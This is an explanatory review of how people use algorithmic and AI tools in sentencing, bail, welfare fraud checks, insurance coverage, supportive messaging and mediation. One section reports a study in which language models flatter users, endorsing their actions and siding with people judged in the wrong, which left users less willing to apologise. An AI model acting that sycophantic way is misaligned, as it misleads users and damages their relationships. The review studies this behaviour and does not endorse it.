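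Virginia was the first American state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, according to *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how the state's judges use the scores. The assessment was meant to identify low-risk drug and property offenders who could receive an alternative to prison. The scores were advisory, so judges could depart from them.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. Yet they detected no improvement in public safety. They also detected no fall in imprisonment, even though the state had explicitly told judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, according to an announcement of a talk by Stevenson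 from Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021).

Part of the explanation is that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people tend to get high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, since a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. If judges are lenient towards the young and also shorten sentences for low-risk older defendants, the public may be no safer. Stevenson and Doleac also note, in a passage quoted by The Washington Informer, that risk predictions explain "only a tiny fraction of the variation in reoffending". Even judges who followed every score might have achieved little.

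The 2019 version also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. This finding runs counter to the worry that people grow complacent with a machine as it becomes familiar. Judges may have learned little from the scores that they did not already know, or may have gone back to old habits once the scores were no longer new.

The evidence on pretrial decisions, where a judge chooses whether to release a defendant before trial, is less complete. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarising research up to 2020, report that risk scores had reduced detention less than their supporters hoped, or not at all, largely because judges varied so much in whether they followed them. Imai and colleagues later ran a randomised evaluation, but Grimon and Mills point out that it involved only one judge, so it cannot show how judges in general respond.

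Uneven compliance with recommendations can also increase inequality between groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention widened after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. If 100 Black and 100 white defendants all have low scores, and judges detain 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white defendants against the recommendation, the overrides produce the whole gap. As with the biased shortlists, this pattern would be visible only in a count of the decisions.

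Judges may also override recommendations more readily in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in Maryland on sentencing recommendations that contained human calculation errors. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that an error had made too lenient, and tended to discount one that an error had made too harsh. The Greek teachers, by contrast, corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an algorithm had given it. An average error rate would not have shown the asymmetry in either case.

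### What overrides reveal about contextual judgement

An override rate alone is poor evidence of contextual judgement. Allegheny's call workers declined to investigate a third of the calls marked for mandatory investigation, and they seem to have chosen fairly well. Virginia's judges used their discretion to favour young defendants, and Kentucky's used theirs in a way that disadvantaged Black defendants. Administrative data typically contain a score, a decision and sometimes an outcome, but not the reason for the decision. A call worker might override a high score because of something the caller said, because a colleague had visited the family last week, or because no investigator was free.

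Outcomes can help distinguish good overrides from bad ones, as long as researchers can observe them for everyone. Suppose call workers send investigators to 30 of 100 families with low scores, and the investigators find a serious problem in 15 of the 30. If half of the other 70 families also had a serious problem, the workers did no better than chance. If far fewer did, the workers probably spotted something that the model missed. Researchers cannot tell which is true, because nobody visited those 70 families. Studies of courts face a similar difficulty, because a defendant in jail has little opportunity to reoffend. Grimon and Mills largely avoided this difficulty by using hospital records, which covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their families.

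Outcomes are a less useful test of a decision when the person making it has a goal other than preventing what the model predicts. In a study that measures only reoffending, a Virginia judge's leniency towards a teenager will count as a mistake, even if the judge understood the risk and accepted it. The judge is still using contextual judgement, by treating youth as a reason for leniency when it only raises the risk score. Sentencing data cannot show whether that judgement is good, because the answer depends on the purpose of punishment.

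Agreement with the score is even harder to interpret, because a call worker who listens to the whole call and concludes that the score is right leaves the same record as one who reads the score and stops listening. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what each worker heard and how they used it. Grimon and Mills had the teams' discussion notes but no transcripts of the calls, so they could see which facts a team wrote down but not which relevant facts it left out.

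## Court cases and official inquiries

Parliaments and courts can demand internal memos and question people under oath, so they can sometimes find out why staff followed a machine's output, which records of scores and decisions do not show. However, they usually step in only after something seems to have gone badly wrong, so their findings are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

Suppose three reviewers at an insurance company each approve a model's mistaken recommendation to end a patient's care. Rosa reads the doctor's notes, which contradict the model, but assumes the model is right. Tom has four minutes for each file and never gets to the notes. Leila reads them and concludes the model is wrong, but her manager penalises anyone who overrides it. Only Rosa shows automation bias. Tom and Leila are responding to pressure from their employer, but the company's records could look the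 same for all three.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state gives parents an allowance for childcare. During the 2010s, a department of the tax administration awarded the allowance and recovered overpayments. It wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded sums they could not afford. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), states that officials judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019. A later check of a random sample found that 94% of these judgements were unjustified by present-day criteria.

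From April 2013 to November 2019, the department used a risk model to choose which applications to check. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, explains how it worked. Staff trained the model on applications they had already judged correct or incorrect. Each month it gave new and changed applications a score from 0 to 1, based on indicators such as income, debts, number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Caseworkers then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had capacity for. The model did not decide whether anyone was entitled to the allowance.

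The caseworkers never saw the score, so they could not defer to it. They also did not know why the model had selected an application, as the Dutch data protection authority confirmed in 2020 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*). Hiding the score may have protected them from anchoring, but they still knew that the file needed checking, and they could not tell whether the model had selected it because of a likely mistake or just a low income. They asked parents for documents and checked these against the legal requirements. If a parent did not send a document, or the department failed to record it properly, the family could wrongly lose its allowance.

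The department then applied an "all or nothing" rule to repayments. If a parent had left out a signature or paid slightly too little of her share of the childcare cost, it reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the state pays 90%, and a parent pays only €1,000 of her €1,200 share. A proportionate rule would reclaim 90% of the missing €200, or €180, but the department would have reclaimed all €10,800. If it also suspected gross negligence, she would have had to repay this in 24 monthly instalments of €450, whatever her income.

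The law did not require the department's strict approach. In 2009, the state's lawyer advised the department to assess each case on its merits, although he considered the strict approach "arguable". The department chose the strict approach anyway, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it until October 2019. The law also had no hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet had rejected one, in effect because it wanted the department to run like a machine. Even a caseworker who understood exactly why a parent was €200 short could do little about it.

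Financial targets made leniency harder still. From 2013, the department received €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the money by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Gerard Blankestijn, its director at the time, testified that this money paid for the intensive-check teams. Those teams handled the applications that the model selected. In December 2018, his successor had to postpone 1,950 parents' objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them were busy meeting the target.

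Some senior officials had doubts. Hans Blokpoel, a former managing director of the tax administration, testified that the all-or-nothing rule had been "a major headache" for him and his superior. Eric Wiebes, the minister responsible from 2014 to 2017, replied that nobody had shown him any such concern. In March 2017, an internal adviser recommended compensating one group of parents, but the department's managers decided not to. These doubts were about the policy, but the inquiry did not establish what ordinary caseworkers thought of the model.

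### Separating the model from the policy

Some of the worst treatment happened without a model. In April 2014, after tips from a municipal health service, officials decided to stop payments to about 302 parents who used the same childminding agency. Investigators did not visit the agency's office until more than a month after that decision, and the conclusion of later discussions with prosecutors was that there was no evidence of fraud there.

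*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits service, tested whether caseworkers were harsher with families the model had selected. It compared those families' files with files the department had checked because the allowance was large.

| Childcare applications | Selected by the model | Selected for a large allowance |
|---|---|---|
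| Files in the sample | 600 | 600 |
| Caseworker asked for documents | 448 | 499 |
| Parent sent nothing, or not everything | 221 | 197 |
| Caseworker then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |

Caseworkers cut or stopped the allowance without first sending a reminder for about two thirds of the parents in the model's group who had not replied in full, and for 93% of those in the other group. The study found no sign that selection by the model led to harsher treatment, which suggests that the harshness came mainly from the department's general practice. But the department regarded both groups as high risk, so the comparison cannot show how caseworkers would have treated families nobody suspected. The researchers looked only at the steps the caseworkers took and did not judge whether the decisions were right.

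Caseworkers cut or stopped the allowance in 60% to 70% of the applications the model selected. This rate is weak evidence that the model was good at finding errors or that caseworkers trusted it, because under the strict rules a missing document was enough to stop an allowance. The department then used these decisions as new training examples, so stopping a family's allowance over paperwork could have made the model more likely to select similar families.

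The model did affect who faced these rules. Until October 2018, the childcare version treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the data protection authority ruled discriminatory. A second letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), reports that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those the model selected. Families on low incomes also received the largest allowances, so they had the most to repay when something went wrong. A fairer model would have changed which parents were checked, but a parent who was €200 short would still have owed €10,800.

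The 2020 inquiry concluded that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and that parents "never had a chance". It did not blame the model, but its remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality. A second inquiry did cover risk profiles. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), again held all three branches responsible, criticised the financial incentives, and found that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse. The 2022 letter had revealed that the scores reached a team that helped to start fraud investigations. But the accounting firm PwC found in 2023 that using the scores in joint projects with other agencies had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

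The Dutch caseworkers do not closely resemble any of the three reviewers. Unlike Rosa, they had no score to trust. The department limited the number of files to what its staff could handle, which is some evidence that they did not share Tom's problem. Neither inquiry describes managers punishing individual caseworkers for leniency, as Leila's managers would. The best-supported explanation is that the rules left them little to decide, since even a caseworker who thought the model was worthless would have had to reclaim the year's allowance.

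### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth alleges pressure tied directly to a model's output. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a model called nH Predict, which compares a patient leaving hospital with earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need care, for example in a nursing home. The estates of two deceased patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and living patients later joined the case.

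The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate to stop paying for care that patients' own doctors considered necessary. They also allege that the company told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day estimate would leave less than five hours' leeway. If it applied to the average across a caseload, an employee could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Either way, an employee who learned on day 18 that a patient had just fallen would have a strong reason to ignore the fall.

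UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. It has described the tool as a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and says its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The two accounts could both be partly true, because a company can call an estimate a guide in its written procedures and still make it binding in practice by setting a target based on it.

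The plaintiffs also allege that more than nine in ten appeals against a refusal succeed. Even if true, this does not mean that the tool is wrong nine times out of ten, because by the plaintiffs' own account very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest.

The court has not ruled on whether any of these allegations are true. According to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), Judge John Tunheim held that federal law overrode several of the claims but allowed those based on the plans' terms to continue. In *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, the lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026) explain that the plaintiffs say these terms promised that clinicians would make the decisions. The main question is therefore whether UnitedHealth broke a promise about who would decide, and the plaintiffs could win on that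 point even if the tool's estimates were accurate.

A court order may make the evidence about pressure on staff clearer. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* adds that the documents include records about whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement.

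The latest entry, from 1 September 2026, is procedural. The magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its formal answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026)). UnitedHealth had asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which broadly holds that courts should not award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had objected that the request came more than a year late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026)).

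If the plaintiffs prove their allegations about discipline, the case will be good evidence that some staff were in Leila's position. It would be much weaker evidence of personal deference, since a company has little need to punish people for departing from a tool they already trust. The allegations about targets do not show whether staff also lacked the time to check, but the documents might.

### Counting incidents of over-reliance

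Single cases cannot show whether problems like these are becoming more common, so Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count them in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They used three language models to classify whether each of 1,339 incidents involved over-reliance, based on its title and description. They counted only the 147 incidents (11%) that all three models classified as involving over-reliance.

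To check these labels, one of the researchers classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on 78. The paper says the models had labelled 50 of the sampled incidents as over-reliance and 50 as not, but its published scores fit only a split of 37 and 63. On that split, the researcher confirmed 26 of the 37 positive labels and found over-reliance in 11 of the other 63 incidents. If the same proportions held across the whole database, the total would be about 310 incidents, more than twice the published count of 147. That estimate depends on one person's reading of 100 short descriptions, so it mainly shows how uncertain the published count is.

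Neither figure is a rate, which would require knowing how many times people used AI to make a decision, including when nothing went wrong. The database also includes only problems that someone noticed and reported. Lawyers who file a brief citing six non-existent cases, an example Ibrahim and colleagues mention, are likely to make the news because the other side can look the cases up. But a nursing home patient whose care ends a week too early may never find out that a model was involved. A rise in the count could therefore reflect more over-reliance, wider use of AI or more attention from journalists.

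The count also includes both personal deference and decisions made by organisations. The instructions to the models covered people who "blindly followed AI recommendations", a lack of human supervision, and the use of AI as the sole decision-maker where a person was needed. Rosa and Tom could both appear in the total. Leila might too, because a short news report would probably say that a reviewer had approved the model's mistake and leave out what her manager had told her.

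## Experiments on empathy when AI assists

Records of over-reliance show what people decided, but not how much attention they paid to the feelings of the person affected. Psychologists have studied empathy more directly, though mostly through written messages and rarely with people who make decisions about others. Their experiments also measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse.

Suppose Nadia volunteers on a support forum, where a stranger writes that he has lost his job and can't face telling his wife. An AI tool suggests the sentence "That sounds like a lot to carry alone", and she adds it to her reply. Other readers may rate the reply as more empathic than one she wrote by herself. The stranger may feel heard, or he may suspect that a machine wrote it and feel brushed off. Nadia may have thought harder about him because of the suggestion, or she may have stopped reading after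 his first line. Any one of these outcomes can be good while the others are bad.

### How empathic the replies look

An experiment from before ChatGPT existed tested a tool much like Nadia's. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) recruited 300 users of TalkLife, a platform where people with mental health problems support one another. After brief empathy training, each participant replied to ten real posts. A tool called HAILEY offered 139 randomly chosen participants edits to their drafts, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" They could accept, rework or ignore each suggestion.

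Other TalkLife users then compared replies from the two groups. They found the AI-assisted reply more empathic in 46.9% of comparisons and the unaided one in 37.4%, and saw no difference in the rest. The researchers also used a program that scores the empathy of a text from 0 to 6.

| Average empathy score (0 to 6) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Those who found the replies hard to write | 1.25 | 1.74 |
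| Those who did not | 1.60 | 1.79 |

The 19.6% increase that Sharma and colleagues emphasise, shown in the first row, is 0.29 points on a six-point scale. The human raters' preference was also modest. The larger gain among people who struggled is plausible but less certain, because participants reported their difficulties only at the end, when the tool may already have changed who found the task hard.

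The lower rows also suggest that AI makes a reply less informative about its writer. People who struggled scored 0.35 points below the others without the tool, and the gap shrank to 0.05 with it.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants did not rely too much on HAILEY, since only 2.6% of them always consulted it and used its suggestions. But frequency of use is a poor measure of over-reliance, as the earlier experiments on advice showed. Some participants complained that HAILEY's suggestions were written as if the participants themselves had been through the same trouble as the person they were answering. Anyone who accepted such a sentence without thinking would have told a distressed stranger something untrue, and the usage figures do not measure how often that happened.

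Later work has tried coaching people instead of editing their text. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 Americans each held three short text conversations with a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Some participants received feedback from an AI coach after each conversation. The researchers used another language model to score whether participants asked questions, acknowledged feelings and showed understanding, and whether they gave unwanted advice, talked about themselves or dismissed the other person's feelings.

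With the coach, 21.6% of participants improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% of those who watched two short teaching videos and 2.9% of those who had no feedback. Most coached participants therefore did not improve by that much, but the average effects were respectable. For instance, coached participants gave less unsolicited advice, by 0.57 standard deviations. In a follow-up, independent human raters tended to see the higher-scoring conversations as more empathic. This is some evidence that AI can build a skill as well as substitute for one, although nobody in the conversations was really in trouble.

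Kumar and colleagues also found that how empathic people considered themselves was unrelated to how empathically they wrote, and that many reported feeling empathy they failed to express. Someone may care a great deal about a friend who has lost a job and still reply with a list of recruitment websites. The wording of a message is therefore poor evidence of how closely the writer is attending, and a tool that raises its rated empathy may not have made the writer more attentive.

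Raters often prefer messages written entirely by AI to messages written by people. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025), 30 people rated replies to nine scenarios for compassion. Replies from two chatbots averaged 4.1 out of 5, and those from health workers recruited online averaged 2.6. Longer replies tended to score higher, so length may explain part of the chatbots' advantage. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* found a similar preference even when the human writers included trained crisis responders. But the raters in these studies were onlookers, so their ratings don't measure how much a message helps the person who receives it.

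### Feeling heard and knowing who wrote it

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation in their own lives and then gave them a reply. They varied who had written the reply and who participants were told had written it. According to a summary by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, AI-written replies made people feel more heard and better understood than human-written ones, but replies of either kind did so less when labelled as AI-written. When the labels were accurate, these two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard whether the reply came from an AI or a human.

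*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, so that the studies could isolate the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. Participants who believed that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because people may believe that a machine understands their problem but not that it shares their pain.

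Professionals may seem less empathic when people believe they used AI. Some participants who were told that a person wrote the reply suspected that AI had helped, and they found the reply less empathic. This is only a correlation, since a wooden reply may itself arouse suspicion. However, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* varied the label directly. In its first experiment, with 1,050 people, medical advice labelled as the work of a doctor with AI seemed less empathic than advice labelled as human. The loss was small, at 0.26 standard deviations, but almost the same as when the label named AI alone (0.27).

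If better wording and suspicion work independently, the outcome of using AI depends on what the recipient believes.

| | Recipient thinks a person wrote it alone | Recipient thinks AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | An ordinary reply | Suspicion does harm, and the wording is no better |
| AI wrote it or helped | The wording is better | Better wording and suspicion may cancel out |

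The case in the top right cell worried participants interviewed for *PeerPen* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen people tried a tool that could either draft a supportive reply or revise their own. They found that it made replying easier, but expected that once such tools were common, readers would start to doubt messages people had written themselves. Kim and colleagues call this authorship spillover. It is the participants' prediction and has not yet been measured, but the label experiments make it believable.

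The penalty for AI does not always cancel its advantage. In the studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose on each trial whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI, and they always got what they chose. They chose humans more often, yet rated the AI's replies higher in quality and better at making them feel heard. The free choice complicates the comparison, because participants may have picked the AI mostly when they expected it to do well. The first two studies also set a low standard for the human replies, which came from student research assistants writing about imaginary misfortunes.

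Mediators express most of their empathy in speech, so none of these experiments matches their work exactly, but the results do suggest a specific risk. In his slides *AI and Mediation*, McLaughlin, of the Singapore International Dispute Resolution Academy, points out that the label does the most damage to replies involving emotional exchange, which he considers central to mediation. If the younger of the two bakery sisters learns that AI drafted the mediator's kind message about her son, she may feel less heard, even if the mediator meant every word.

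### Little direct evidence on attention

If people respond less well to AI-assisted messages, that doesn't show that the sender was less attentive. Researchers could test whether AI makes professionals less attentive by having them interview someone with and without an AI aid, asking them what the person was feeling, and comparing their answers with the person's own account. Few studies have measured attention this directly. The existing evidence is mostly ratings of messages, people's impressions of their own work, and results from other tasks.

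*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026), a commentary, warns that AI may fragment psychologists' attention, so that they miss emotional cues and form weaker bonds with clients. Its evidence includes a survey of the general public that linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, an experiment in which people wrote essays with a chatbot, and the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result is uncertain. Van Zyl acknowledges extrapolating where research on psychologists is missing. The argument deserves testing, but therapists may overlook a client's shame for different reasons than endoscopists overlook polyps.

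Other studies are closer to the question but don't answer it. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and Merzdorf (2026) had 401 people write about their gratitude, in some cases as a letter. One version of the tool suggested text as they wrote, and the other asked reflective questions when they paused. People found the version that suggested text easier to use, but those who accepted more of its suggestions felt less in control of what they wrote. Accepting suggestions may make writers less involved, or less involved writers may accept more suggestions. The researchers measured the writers' sense of agency, not how much they thought about the person they were thanking.

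If anything, the evidence from real consultations suggests the opposite. Patients in the PreA trial rated their doctors as more attentive when the doctors had an AI summary, even though the patients knew they had used the chatbot.

### Agreeable AI and willingness to repair a conflict

There is stronger evidence that AI can change how people regard someone they have quarrelled with. Sycophantic models, which agree with their users too readily, could make each side of a dispute more certain of its own case. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is, and found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts whose writers the community had judged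 to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that was either agreeable or critical. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

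| Agreeable reply compared with critical reply | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, probably because people already have opinions about their own quarrels, but they were still clear after a single conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

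One likely reason is that the agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may have led users to pay less attention to that person's feelings. But the analysis was exploratory, and nobody varied how often the replies mentioned the other person while holding the level of agreement constant.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the gap of 1.04 points in the last row could arise mostly because agreement made people surer of themselves or mostly because criticism made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The extra certainty can reasonably be called an error in the imagined conflicts, because outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. Outsiders had not judged people's own conflicts, and some of those who refused to apologise may have been in the right.

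In the second experiment, half of the participants read that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from a person trusted its source more and rated the same words as better advice. But the label had no significant effect on how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that a message comes from AI may therefore make it less comforting without making it much less persuasive, so disclosure alone may not protect users.

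These participants, however, were parties to a conflict, not professionals deciding about other people. Suppose the elder sister describes the bakery dispute to a chatbot the night before a mediation, and it replies that after all her years of work she doesn't owe anyone half the price. She may arrive surer of herself and less interested in why her sister needs money by the spring. That would make the mediator's job harder, even if the mediator hadn't used AI. It is a separate question whether mediators would also become less open to one side after consulting an agreeable model. They usually have less to defend than the sisters, so flattery may affect them less. But a mediator who has privately decided that the younger sister is being greedy could still describe the case in a way that makes the model more likely to agree.

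### Note-taking in psychiatric consultations

A small study in Dubai comes closest to observing professionals' attention. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) held group discussions with eight psychiatrists and four actors trained to play patients. The psychiatrists had just conducted some consultations in which they typed their own notes and others in which an AI system recorded the conversation and drafted the note for them to edit.

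Both groups felt that the psychiatrists were more present when they did not have to type. One actor, playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, picked at her dress. When the AI took notes, the psychiatrist noticed the first time she did it, but when the psychiatrist was typing, she had to do it much more before the psychiatrist noticed. Psychiatrists also said they felt freer to ask about past trauma and could console a crying patient without worrying about the notes. One of the eight psychiatrists, though, felt no difference in empathy with the AI.

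The actor's account is encouraging because it describes something a psychiatrist did, not just how the psychiatrist felt. But the AI consultations always came second. By then the psychiatrists had practised and were more familiar with the scenarios, so they might have spotted the picking sooner anyway. The study was also small, and by the time of the discussions the researchers already knew the favourable results of the earlier quantitative study. The account is a good reason to measure how quickly psychiatrists notice such cues, with the order of the consultations randomised, but it is weak evidence that AI improves their attention.

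The participants worried mostly about what happens after the conversation. Some feared anchoring, in which the AI summary's first description of the patient would bias the psychiatrist's own reasoning. One clinician remarked that "10 people with depression are 10 different people". Another feared that a system unable to learn a psychiatrist's individual style would make every doctor's notes the same. The system had already turned ordinary speech into standard terms, recording that a patient who said she heard no voices "denied auditory hallucinations". Standard terms are convenient for colleagues, but the patient's own words may distinguish her from other patients. AI's expressions of sympathy may be similarly uniform. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes them as popular with readers but built to a template.

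The draft could also be wrong or incomplete. One note described a patient's mood as euphoric when it was not. The system only heard the consultation, so one psychiatrist began telling patients aloud that they were fidgeting, so that the note would include it. A psychiatrist who notices a case-specific detail like this but doesn't mention it aloud can add it while editing, but may not think to if they trust a fluent draft.

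An AI that drafts notes can therefore free the psychiatrist's attention and standardise the description of the patient in the same consultation. The psychiatrist may notice more during the conversation but record less of it afterwards, because the draft already looks finished. How much this matters probably depends on who uses the note. A psychiatrist who sees the patient again next week may remember the picking and the tears, but a colleague who takes over the case has only the standard phrases. A mediator with such a system might watch the elder sister's face more closely when someone mentions their father, then accept a summary that says she was "reluctant to sell", which could describe either grief or resentment.

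## Tests of AI as mediator and of its cultural knowledge

When a mediator defers to an AI, how much the parties lose depends partly on how well the AI mediates. If it handles disputes better than the mediator would alone, deference may help the parties. Mediation rarely has a known correct answer, so researchers use measures such as whether the parties settle, how angry they become and how much they get of what they wanted.

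### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

The most direct test, Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), put an AI mediator into live disputes. In it, 164 people in the United States played an online seller quarrelling with a customer. The customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed that the wrong one had arrived. The seller thought the customer had misread the listing and refused a refund, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. Sellers first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered to them, and could earn a bonus by getting what they valued most.

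Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and the rest had none. The human mediators were 50 novices recruited online. In the AI condition, a small model rated the need to step in on a scale of 1 to 10 after each message, and a larger model wrote to the parties whenever the score was above 7. The human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions, which were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, but to step in if they became hostile, got stuck or misunderstood each other.

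| | AI mediator | Novice mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without agreement | 26 (47.3%) | 29 (58.0%) | 32 (54.2%) |
| Opportunities the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in the second row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The AI and the novices differed by 10.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −8 to 30), so the AI may have prevented many failures or caused a few.

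The clearest benefit was calmer language. Another model scored the emotions in each message from 0 to 1, and the sellers' negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness combined) fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. It did not fall significantly around the novices' messages. Mediators tend to step in when tempers are high, and tempers often cool without help, so Hale and Gratch also had the small model mark where it would have stepped in during the unmediated disputes. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points either, which suggests that the AI's messages made a difference.

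The scoring is less convincing. Across 50 messages, the model's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.58 for anger, 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Two of the three emotions in the combined measure were therefore close to noise, and the result for anger alone was not quite significant (p = 0.07). A seller answering a concrete proposal may also write calmly while still furious.

The AI made many more concrete proposals than the novices. In one, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and both sides would post neutral updates to their reviews. A typical novice just told the parties that they would have to compromise. Concrete proposals should help most when the two sides want different things, such as when the buyer cares mainly about the refund and the seller about the review. In those disputes, sellers scored more points with the AI than with a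 novice (p = 0.04 for the interaction). The evidence for a similar effect on the two sides' combined points was slightly weaker (p = 0.056).

However, both kinds of mediator could see what each side had said it valued. A real mediator usually has to find this out, often in private meetings with each side. The experiment therefore tested how well an AI can build a deal from known interests, but not whether it can discover them.

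Another AI, GPT-4o, played every buyer because Hale and Gratch wanted disputes heated enough to need a mediator, and human buyers often stay calm. Using an AI may have made the disputes unlike those between people. When the same research group ran the scenario with people in both roles and novice mediators, about a fifth of disputes ended without agreement, compared with more than half in this experiment. All the participants lived in the United States and communicated only by text. They learned which of the others were AI only after the dispute, so the experiment could not test whether an AI mediator works less well when people know it is an AI, as the studies of feeling heard might suggest.

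Models may also write differently from people in ways that matter to the parties. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) compared messages that models and people wrote to calm online arguments. The models' messages were much longer and harder to read. People asked more questions and addressed the participants as "you" more often. But Hale and Gratch's AI asked for clarification more often than the novices did, so how often a model asks questions may depend on its instructions and on who it is compared with.

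### Novices who acted like the model

The earlier study with human buyers seems to suggest that mediators would do better by following an AI's advice. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded 98 disputes, each with a buyer, a seller and a novice mediator. They then removed the mediator's messages from the transcripts and asked GPT-4o where it would have stepped in. In the half of disputes where the mediator's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended without agreement, compared with 29% in the other half. Both parties also tended to feel better about the outcome, the process and each other when the timing was closer.

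The mediators never saw the model's advice, so the study could not test whether following it helps. The link could easily arise because some disputes are simpler to settle. In a calm dispute, a novice and a model may both stay silent, which counts as a perfect match, and the parties will probably settle anyway.

The way the researchers measured timing adds to the problem. After each message, they took the number of times the mediator had stepped in so far, minus the number of times the model would have, and then added up the sizes of these differences:

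Distance = sum over all messages of |mediator's interventions so far − model's interventions so far|

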